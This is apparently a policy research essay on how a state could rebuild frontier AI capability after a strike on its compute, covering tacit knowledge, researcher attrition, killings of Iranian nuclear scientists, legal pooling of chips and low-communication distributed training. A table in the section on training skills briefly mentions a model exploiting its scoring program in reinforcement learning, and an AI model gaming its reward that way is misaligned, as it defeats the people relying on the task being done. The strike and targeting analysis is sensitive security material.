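The best-known study of this problem, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argues that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons even if the documents survived. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people have not fully put into words and perhaps cannot. People learn tacit skills by working alongside someone who has them, and lose them without practice. If a generation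 of practitioners leaves no successors, anyone who wants the skill back must reinvent it, which may be as hard as inventing it was.

MacKenzie reprints the study in *Knowing Machines*. Part of the study's evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its planners made room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

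MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but these still left out important physics, and a forecast within 25 percent of a test result counted as "pretty good." Designers therefore relied on judgment about which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers. Another had tried and failed to write down what he knew in a classified textbook.

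The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that documents alone don't transfer know-how. Soviet scientists had a spy's detailed description of the first American device, yet took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests, both in 1953, failed.

There are good replies to the argument, several from MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves. Later programs knew that a bomb was possible, which saved them from giving up or trying every approach at once. They could hire people with related skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. A cruder design might also have needed less skill. The Soviet program had to build an industry to make the bomb's materials, so its four years do not measure how long the design skills took to acquire. Livermore's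 failures came partly from its decision to try new designs instead of copying old ones. Some of the designers who stressed the importance of judgment were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time.

Dennis (2013) concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He adds that equipment often comes to replace skill. Copying DNA in a laboratory once required a technician with "golden hands," but now requires a machine and some training.

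The main weakness of the analogy for a state that has lost its compute is that MacKenzie and Spinardi have in mind a gap of about two generations. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a "weak" decline, in which production stops but the people, knowledge and institutions remain, and a "strong" one, in which they break down or disappear. A technology can return fairly easily from a weak decline. A state that loses its clusters but keeps its researchers is worse off than after a weak decline, because the equipment is gone, but it still has most of what a strong decline would remove.

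A closer parallel is the three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees, designers came to trust their computer programs more as the pause went on, especially after some senior staff left. A later test showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of aging, which cast doubt on many existing weapons. AI researchers with only small clusters would also have to predict how large training runs would behave without being able to check their predictions. They would not lose their judgment in a year or two, but their first large run after the gap might fail in ways they had not expected.

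### What training a frontier model takes

Much of the skill in training a model is noticing when something has gone wrong and deciding what to do about it. The problem can be in the cluster, the training run, the choice of data, or reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Skill | What the files can hold | What experienced people add |
|---|---|---|
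| Running a large cluster | Software that finds faults and restarts jobs | Telling a hardware fault from a software one, and knowing the quirks of the site |
| Diagnosing a failing run | Logs, error curves and past remedies | Deciding whether to wait, return to a checkpoint or start again |
| Choosing data | The data, the filters and the results of trials | A sense of which sources are worth a trial |
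| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring programs and code | Spotting that a model is exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task |

Meta's OPT is unusually well documented because its developers published the logbook of the training run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When training became unstable, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and made smaller updates to the weights. Anyone can read what the team did, but someone facing a different fault would still have to work out how to fix it.

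Some of this craft has since become routine. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that the model's main training run had no unrecoverable instability and never returned to an earlier checkpoint. This is one company's account of a successful run, and it reveals much less about how DeepSeek chose its data than about how it designed the model. But it fits Dennis's point that skills turn into equipment, or in this case into software.

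An AI laboratory probably keeps more of its knowledge in files than a weapons laboratory does. Its product is software, so no machinist has to reproduce it by hand, and the code records every step the computers carried out. AI researchers can also run many small experiments and see results within hours or days, while weapons designers had few full tests to learn from. Newcomers to AI should therefore learn faster, although nobody has measured how long it takes.

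Even if every researcher stayed, replacing the lost chips with a different type could make some of their know-how obsolete. A team that had spent two years learning the faults of one type of chip would have to learn those of another, and the code might need extensive changes.

### How few people are enough

Author lists give a rough idea of team sizes. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 31 authors, and *OPT* has 19. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names about 200 people, including some who labeled data or worked on business and compliance. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists more than 500, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) more than 3,000. The longest lists include many people who played small parts, and all of the lists omit most of the outside workers who built the machines and supplied the data. DeepSeek's list is probably the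 best guide to the minimum team for a frontier model of its time, which would be one or two hundred people.

New companies have also caught up quickly. A group that included GPT-3's lead author, Tom Brown, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and two years later it had one of the strongest models available.

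These companies brought tacit knowledge with them, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. DeepSeek is a harder test of their argument, because more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work, according to a 2025 study by Zegart and Johnston for the Hoover Institution. Yet DeepSeek, founded in 2023, had a model near the frontier in under two years. It could build on published research, and its parent company, a hedge fund, had already run a cluster of about 10,000 chips. DeepSeek had therefore acquired some of the skill from a neighboring field, much as bomb programs did from nuclear power.

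Knowing that something is possible helps in AI too. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later.

These examples are all successes, and other well-funded companies have tried and fallen short. Still, a state that had lost only its compute would start in a better position than any of these companies did, because it would already have a team that had worked together on frontier models. Two years is therefore a reasonable upper limit for rebuilding know-how if a good part of that team survives and has enough chips.

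pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that laboratories have similar abilities largely because researchers often change employers and take secrets with them. The post gives no figures, but the founding of Anthropic and xAI supports the claim. This movement gives a state some protection against losing a team, since other laboratories in the country will have people who know roughly what the damaged one knew. pimpale also thinks governments might restrict the movement of researchers once they treat AI secrets as a matter of national security. That would keep knowledge from rivals, but it would also leave fewer people in the country who could replace a lost team.

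### Why a strike on hardware would spare most researchers

Companies build clusters where they can get power and land, and put research offices where people want to live. OpenAI, for example, is headquartered in San Francisco, and one of its largest sites is in Abilene, Texas, more than 2,000 kilometers away. Researchers start and monitor training runs over a network and seldom need to see the machines. If the Texas site were struck, researchers in San Francisco would lose access to its chips but would not be in danger.

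The people at risk would be the technicians, electricians, guards and construction workers on the site. Few of them know how to train a model, but they know the building, its cooling and its wiring, and the owner would need that knowledge for repairs. Counting only researchers would leave out this loss. The owner could bring in replacements with similar skills from other data centers, but they would have to learn the layout of a damaged site.

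Researchers could end up working closer to the chips if developers adopted the draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues, because some researchers might have to work inside the isolated facilities it describes. A developer that put its best researchers next to its chips to stop spies would also expose those researchers to a strike.

### The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists

Iran is the main modern case in which a weapons program lost experts as well as equipment. Physics Today's *Three national newspapers spotlight killings of Iranian nuclear scientists* names two scientists who died in 2010, one who died in 2011 and a chemical engineer who died in 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons program, died in 2020. Counts of the deaths before 2025 differ. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day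 War* (2025) counts six before June 2025, while Telangana Today's *Why do nations target nuclear scientists* counts ten since 2007.

The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran killed many more scientists. Israel's military at first said it had killed nine and called their deaths a "significant blow," according to AFP's *Israel says strikes killed 9 Iran nuclear scientists* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security later identified 19 dead, 11 of them from an Israeli list. Of those 11, nine had worked on Iran's original bomb program, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004, and six had been senior managers in the organization that succeeded it. They were experts in explosives, computer simulation, testing and other fields, and their average age was 60.

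The institute found no evidence that the other eight had belonged to either weapons organization. One was an AI expert who may have died only because he was in a neighboring building, and another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. The number of weapons experts lost was therefore probably closer to 11 than to 19.

| Source | Judgment of the effect |
|---|---|
| Israel's ambassador to France | A setback of "quite a number of years" |
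| Institute for Science and International Security | Recovery may be far harder and slower than after earlier killings |
| Iranian officials | Hundreds of scientists can take over |
| President of the university that lost five professors | Others can fill the gap, but it will take time |

Dawn reported the ambassador's statement, which comes from an Associated Press interview, along with analysts' view that Iran has other scientists who can take over. Both governments had obvious reasons to claim what they did. The institute argues in more detail that only a few people knew how all the parts of such a secret program fitted together, that Israel also destroyed records, and that threats against other scientists would discourage recruits. But the institute's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* said only that the deaths had disrupted Iran's ability to build weapons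 "in the short term." Ten of the 11 had also held university posts, so they had probably trained some of their successors.

The longer record suggests that targeting scientists has a limited effect. Millennium Post's *Nuclear scientists have long been targets in covert ops* reports that the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark collected nearly 100 cases of states doing so between 1944 and 2025. In a version of the article carried by Georgia Tech, they conclude that such losses may delay a program but are unlikely to destroy it, and could make the country want nuclear weapons more. William Tobey reached a similar judgment in a 2012 article, and a Belfer Center summary of it describes the possible advantages of targeting scientists as "modest at best." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished the article in 2020 with an introductory note citing a press report that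 Fakhrizadeh's death would have little effect on Iran's nuclear program at that time.

None of these sources estimates how many months of delay the loss of researchers alone caused. In 2025 the Iranian scientists died during a campaign that also damaged buildings, equipment and records, so even the time Iran eventually takes to recover would not show how much of the delay came from their deaths.

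Iran's case is most relevant to a secret AI project. Several AI companies publish research, hire from one another and employ hundreds of people who understand large parts of the work, so losing 11 experts would do much less damage. If a government moved its program into a single project and let only a few people see all of the work, the project would depend on them much as Iran's did on its experts.

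### Losing people who are still alive

A state can lose researchers even if they all survive. Those without enough chips to test their ideas would have a strong reason to work elsewhere, and a rival with working clusters would have a strong reason to recruit them. The harm to the state depends on where they go. A researcher who moves to a rival country takes tacit knowledge along, while one who moves to another domestic laboratory still contributes to the national effort and might be more useful there if it has more chips.

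The length of the outage matters more than any single departure. Suppose that a laboratory has 200 researchers and hires nobody:

| Share of staff who leave each month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 188 | 177 | 157 |
| 2 percent | 177 | 157 | 123 |
| 5 percent | 147 | 108 | 58 |

If 2 percent of its researchers left each month, the laboratory would still have more than three-quarters of its team after a year. At 5 percent, it would have fewer than 60 people after two years. The best-known researchers would be more likely to leave because they receive the most offers. One departure can also lead to others when colleagues leave together, as the founders of Anthropic did.

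Nuclear industries have had such losses too. Ritchie lists retirements, career changes and missing records among the ways organizations forget, and cites research that found these in Eastern Europe's nuclear power industries after the Soviet Union collapsed. Other countries can benefit from these losses. Dennis reports that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach it about detonators.

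A government can try to prevent people from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Travel limits reduce recruitment by foreign employers and the risk that researchers reveal secrets abroad, but they also cut researchers off from colleagues and may put off foreigners and citizens who were thinking of returning. They don't stop anyone from taking another kind of job at home. Higher pay, patriotism after an attack and a share of the surviving chips might keep more people in place, and even a small cluster would let them keep practicing.

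### When part of the research staff is software

Researchers and chips are harder to treat as separate assets in 2026 than they were until recently, because AI systems now do part of the research and need chips to run. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it says Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

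A laboratory that loses its compute now also loses the AI that does part of its research work. The percentages do not measure the size of that loss, because code is only one part of research, and people still choose goals, review the work and judge the results. Without Claude, Anthropic's staff would write more of the code themselves, as they did in early 2025, when the company was already making frontier models. They would work more slowly, but far less than 80 percent of the research would stop.

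A laboratory would also be unlikely to lose all of its AI labor, since inference needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. How much it kept would depend on how much compute its AI workers had used before the strike, which Anthropic's two percentages do not reveal. If a tenth of the compute survives:

| Share of the original compute that AI workers used | Share of the surviving compute they would need |
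|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 200 percent, so at most half the work could continue |

In the first case, the laboratory could keep all its AI workers running with little of its remaining compute. In the second, it would have to choose between AI labor and experiments. Cutting off customers would not free any more compute, because the table already assigns every surviving chip to the laboratory's own use.

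The two losses also overlap. pimpale points out that even unlimited AI ability would stop speeding up research once experiments became the bottleneck. A laboratory with a tenth of its chips would reach that point much sooner, and would have less use for thousands of AI workers writing code for experiments it could not run. It might instead use some of them to plan the remaining experiments more carefully. If an estimate already assumes slower research because of lost compute, and that reduction includes the chips that ran the AI workers, subtracting their labor as well would count the same loss twice.

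AI labor has one advantage over human labor in a recovery, because a laboratory can preserve it by backing up the model's weights, whereas engineers may emigrate. Some skills that the engineers could not fully write down may now exist in a model that the laboratory can copy. But the surviving engineers may have had less practice at the work the model took over and may know less about code they did not write. If Claude's share of the work keeps growing as it did between February and August, a laboratory that loses both its chips and its best model will find it harder each year to go back to having its engineers do that work.

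## Training again on the compute that survives

Once the researchers have a checkpoint, they still need chips. They can get them most quickly by using those that survived the strike, most of which will probably belong to someone other than the country's leading laboratory.

### Who uses a country's compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably ran smaller developers' models, scientific software and the systems that choose which posts and ads social media users see, among other things.

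Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column compares these estimates with Epoch AI's rough figure of 16 million for chips in operation worldwide at the time.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11 percent |
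| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4 percent |

These are rough estimates. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

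Laboratories also use much of their own compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so inference made up about 40 percent of the combined total.

### How pooling can make up for a strike

A government could pool compute by transferring most of what survives in the country to one AI project. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, its leading laboratory holds 25 of them, and a strike destroys 70, spread evenly over all owners. Two further assumptions come from a 2026 model of strikes on AI compute. The laboratory uses 37 percent of its compute to serve customers, and pooling gives it 90 percent of whatever survives, all for research.

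| | Before the strike | After it, without pooling | After it, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Leader's research | 15.75 | 7.5, if it drops its customers | 27 |
| Everything else | 84.25 | 22.5 | 3 |

The country has lost 70 percent of its compute, yet the leader has 71 percent more for research than before. If the government had pooled the country's compute without being attacked, the leader would have had 90 units, so the state still lost a great deal in the strike.

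The strike must destroy more than a certain share of the country's compute to do that:

Break-even loss = 1 − (leader's share × share of its compute spent on research ÷ share of surviving compute it receives)

In the example this is 1 − (0.25 × 0.63 ÷ 0.9), or 82.5 percent. The result depends mostly on how much of the country's compute the leader already had:

| Leader's share before the strike | Break-even loss |
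|---|---|
| 10 percent | 93 percent |
| 15 percent | 90 percent |
| 25 percent | 82.5 percent |
| 40 percent | 72 percent |
| 50 percent | 65 percent |
| 80 percent | 44 percent |

A 25 percent share was probably too high for the United States at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of world compute at 10 to 15 percent. If three-quarters of the world's AI compute was in the United States, including all of OpenAI's, then OpenAI had 13 to 20 percent of the national total, and the break-even loss was between 86 and 91 percent.

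But the leaders' share is rising. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling every year. In an Epoch AI illustration, the top two developers start with 20 percent of world compute, expand a third faster than the world total, and hold about 80 percent within five years. A government would then gain much less from pooling chips, because the leaders would already have most of them.

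The 37 percent figure is closer to the evidence. If the leader used half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, the break-even loss in the example would rise to 86 percent.

All of these figures compare the leader's research compute with what it had just before the strike. Without a strike, that compute would have passed 27 units in less than five months if it had doubled every six months, about as fast as OpenAI's total compute grew in 2024 and 2025. To stay ahead of that growth for longer, the leader would need new chips. In the strike model, it also gets 90 percent of those, and pooling then nearly cancels the effect of even a strike on both data centers and chip factories.

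### What everyone else would lose

The gain comes from other users, whose compute falls from 84 units to 3. They would include the laboratory's own customers, and many companies would lose AI tools they had built into their work. Armed forces also want these systems. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened Anthropic with legal compulsion over the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models. A country that has just been attacked might want more AI for its military than before.

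The state could take less than 90 percent of the surviving compute. After a 70 percent loss, it could leave more than 14 of the 30 surviving units with other users without the leader's research compute falling below its old level. After an 80 percent loss, it could leave just over four of 20. A government could therefore protect hospitals, banks and the army after a moderate strike while its AI project continues at the old pace, but after a very heavy strike it would have to choose between them and the project.

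An attacker would also be unlikely to spread the damage evenly. If it destroyed all 25 of the leader's units and 45 units belonging to others, the leader would have nothing without pooling, but the pool would still contain 27 units. However, the largest training clusters would be gone, and the surviving units would be spread over smaller sites with older or different chips. Pooling them would make up for the loss only if they were at least 58 percent as useful as the compute they replaced, since 15.75 is 58 percent of 27.

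### The legal power to take compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they owned the same share of the chips in the United States, the government could reach most of those chips through five companies. But to collect 90 percent, it would also have to reach many smaller owners. If it collected 71 percent, the break-even loss in the example would fall to 78 percent.

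The main American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and carry them out ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. Another part of the act let the government requisition property, but that power ended in 1953 and Congress later repealed it.

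Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that agencies regularly use the priority power, including to buy software and IT services. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when they used it to ration metals such as copper and aluminum. Cloud companies already rent out chips, so an order to serve the government first would cover a service they normally sell. Meta, however, uses many of its chips to run its own social networks. By default, the regulations let a company refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform, so the government might need the less tested allocation power to add those chips to the pool.

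The government would also have to pass the compute on to the leading laboratory, perhaps through a public cloud. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university policy program, argues that the president could already use the act to acquire AI chips for such a cloud. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the allocation power might best suit an emergency.

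Rozenshtein reports that a company that objected would probably obey under protest, since willful refusal is a crime, and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Few judges would be eager to grant one after an attack on the country. A lawsuit would probably delay pooling by days or weeks, if at all.

The Defense Production Act might not be in force when the compute is lost, however. Its main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress let them lapse on 30 September 2025 before reviving them in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An August bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the next expiry date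 from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a law extending various expiring powers to that date.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 but limit its priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would hardly matter after a strike, because the president could declare an emergency the same day.

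China's government has broader formal powers. Its National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilization and its own reserves fall short. Owners must comply and are entitled to compensation. State-owned telecom companies also run large data centers, and officials can often get private operators to cooperate without invoking any law.

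Private contracts can also move compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one site and all of another, Colossus 1, a data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. A leading laboratory with enough money of its own or from the government might therefore begin collecting chips before any order arrived. Without an order, though, it might not be able to reclaim even the chips that run its own models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a partner's cloud hosts a laboratory's models, the laboratory may be unable to switch those chips to research.

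### Why scattered chips are hard to use together

Combining 27 units into one training cluster takes more than legal control of them. In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips hold identical copies of the model. Each group works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups then average these changes and update their weights, so the copies are identical again when the next step begins.

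If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, each group has to send about two terabytes at every step. Inside a cluster, thousands of fast connections carry the data at once. A single connection of 10 gigabits a second between two cities would take 27 minutes to send it. If the computation in each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

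A state can train one model across several sites if the links between them are fast enough. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers at once, using ordinary synchronized training over its own network. A state whose surviving sites already have such links could do the same, but if it has to combine sites from different owners, there may not be enough fiber between them.

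Mixing different types of chips causes further trouble. When every group must finish before the next step can start, the fastest chips sit idle until the slowest are done. Engineers can give slower chips fewer examples, but they also have to make each slice of the model fit on the chip with the least memory and get different makers' communication software to work together. In the United States, the pool would include Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic already uses all three, so it could use such a pool more easily than a laboratory that has worked with only one.

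### Training with less communication

One way around slow links is to exchange data less often. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data, typically for several hundred steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The sites exchange and average these differences.
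4. A second optimizer applies the average difference to the starting weights. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which smooths the path. The result is the starting point for the next round.

The table shows how much this helps two sites training a trillion-weight model. It assumes ten-second steps, exchanges of two terabytes in each direction, and chips that sit idle during each exchange.

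| Connection between sites | Time per exchange | Time spent computing, with an exchange every step | Time spent computing, with an exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.6 percent | 76 percent |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | 6 percent | 97 percent |
| 1,000 gigabits a second | 16 seconds | 38 percent | 99.7 percent |

Later versions send the data while the chips continue to calculate, which removes much of the remaining wait.

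The drawback is that the models at different sites diverge between exchanges, and their average can be worse than a single model trained on all of the data together. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this effect on a small language model. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity, two machines | Perplexity, four machines | Data exchanged by two machines |
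|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step | 34.13 | 34.12 | 200,000 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 35.35 | 33.33 | 94 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 36.37 | 35.99 | 24 GB |

With two machines, DiLoCo's perplexity was 4 to 7 percent worse. With four, it was slightly better at the shorter interval and about 5 percent worse at the longer one. The reported traffic fell about 2,000-fold at the shorter interval, but exchanging data once every 128 steps should reduce it only 128-fold, so the two methods' traffic figures may not be directly comparable.

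The loss may shrink as models grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the policy problems these methods raise, cites work by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo became more effective with model size and in some settings beat ordinary training. It adds that these methods tolerate rounds in which only some sites can exchange results. That would be useful in a war, when a site might lose power or its connection mid-run.

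Public demonstrations of training across distant sites are still much smaller than frontier training runs. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents and kept the chips busy 83 percent of the time. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, has 72 billion weights, and its participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, its training took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly 1/140 of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a system for models with more than 100 billion weights. Laboratories may have gone further in private, since they have commercial reasons to connect their own sites and little reason to publish their methods.

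These results suggest that pooled compute could pass the 58 percent mark, but not always by a wide margin. If slow links leave the chips computing 76 percent of the time, drift between the sites wastes a tenth of the work, and mixed chip types waste 15 percent of the rest, the pool is 58 percent as useful as a single cluster. After a 70 percent loss, the leader would then have about as much useful compute as it started with, instead of 71 percent more. With faster links and a single type of chip, it would keep most of that gain.

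### Restarting the run

Suppose the leader has secured a large surviving cluster. Its previous users first have to save their work and leave. Engineers then install the laboratory's software, test the chips and the cables between them, and remove faulty machines. They load the checkpoint, dividing it differently if necessary to fit the new number of chips. Finally, they rerun some training steps from the old cluster and check that the model's errors match the old logs. A mismatch could be due to a bad chip, a software fault or a damaged file.

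The time it takes to set up new hardware is a rough upper limit on the time needed to get surviving compute ready for training. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 to get newly delivered machines ready for paying customers, and only weeks by the end of that year. A cluster that was already running should take less time, perhaps days to a few weeks if it has the same type of chips as the lost one.

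Breakdowns would continue after the restart. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would break down about 50 times a day. The run would lose about a third of every day if it stopped for ten minutes each time, or 7 percent if it stopped for two. Chips that had been through a fire or a sudden loss of cooling would probably fail more often, so a team might do better to leave out machines that might be damaged.

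A smaller cluster can continue the same run if each chip handles more examples per step. The model should then learn in nearly the same way, only more slowly. A run with two months left on 100,000 chips would need about eight months on 25,000 equally fast ones.

### Moving to another maker's chips

Weights are the same numbers on any chip, but some of the code that uses them is specific to one type of chip. Most AI developers write their programs in general software such as PyTorch, which runs on many types of hardware. That software relies on short programs called kernels, which perform the heaviest calculations and which engineers tune by hand for a particular chip. To move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, a team has to replace Nvidia's software layer, CUDA, with Huawei's CANN, rewrite or replace its special kernels, and switch to Huawei's communication software. It may also need a different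 number format. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly with one-byte numbers, which Huawei's 910-series chips do not support directly.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed the training problems for delaying the model beyond its planned May release.

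Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 it described training the 718-billion-weight Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The chips achieved 30 percent of their theoretical top speed, which is respectable for a model of that type. But Huawei designed the model to suit the chips, and its engineers knew both. A laboratory moving a half-finished run to different chips would have to keep its existing model design.

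Given the two cases, it is reasonable to allow several months for a laboratory's first move to unfamiliar chips, and almost no time if it already trains on both types. China would face this problem more often than the United States if a strike destroyed its Nvidia clusters and left its Huawei clusters intact. It could prepare by having its laboratories do part of their training on Huawei chips in peacetime, even if this slowed them somewhat.

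### Work that needs less compute

The leader can use some of its surviving compute for experiments instead of putting it all into one big training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models. Many experiments test an idea on a small model, and each of these can run at a different site without a fast link to the others.

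| Work | Need for closely connected chips | Suitability for scattered sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a frontier model | Very high | Poor without fast links or a method such as DiLoCo |
| Reinforcement learning | High for updating the model, low for its practice attempts | Good for the attempts |
| Distillation | Moderate | Good if the smaller model fits at one site |
| Small experiments | Low | Very good |

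A model's attempts during reinforcement learning are a form of inference, so scattered sites can generate them and send back only text and scores. One well-connected cluster then updates the model and periodically sends out new weights.

Post-training can also take little compute. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for pre-training V3 and 5,000 for post-training. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so that ratio is out of date for reasoning models. But a laboratory can stop post-training at almost any point and still have a usable model, while a half-finished pre-training run may produce nothing better than the model the laboratory already has.

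Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A smaller model with most of the same ability needs fewer chips per user, so the state could restore more services with its surviving compute or return some of that compute to research. Distillation would not advance the frontier, however.

Even without pooling, a leading developer that lost most of its compute would still have a lot left. A tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 174,000 H100s. The company had the equivalent of about 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so a 90 percent loss would have returned it to roughly its compute of spring 2024, but with better algorithms.

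Whether the leader should resume its big run immediately depends on when a larger cluster will be ready. Suppose the run needs two more months on 100,000 chips, but only 25,000 are available until the full cluster is ready after five months. The leader would finish a little before the end of month 6 if it restarted at once, or at the end of month 7 if it waited for the full cluster. Restarting early gains about five weeks but uses 25,000 chips for five months, and a laboratory with promising experiments to run might get more from those chips by running the experiments first.

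## Renting or borrowing compute abroad

After a strike on its own territory, a state may not have to wait for new chips if it can use those still running in other countries. Renting is already normal in the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. Researchers who work over a network can use a cluster in Malaysia about as easily as one in Texas. Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than inference, which works better close to users.

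### Four ways to get foreign chips

The quickest source is a site that the state's own companies already run in another country. Moving a training run there should take days to a few weeks, the same as moving it to a surviving cluster at home. A company without such a site has to build one and fill it with chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from November 2026, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, returned all the applications without acting on them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that companies headquartered in China need a US license for advanced chips even at sites outside China.

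A company can also sign a commercial lease with a cloud provider. They agree on the number of chips, the price and the term, and the provider checks the customer's identity and opens access. The customer could start within weeks if the chips are running and available, but large leases often cover chips that the provider has not yet installed. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, allows at least three to six months for testing and commissioning, on top of any wait for the building and the chips.

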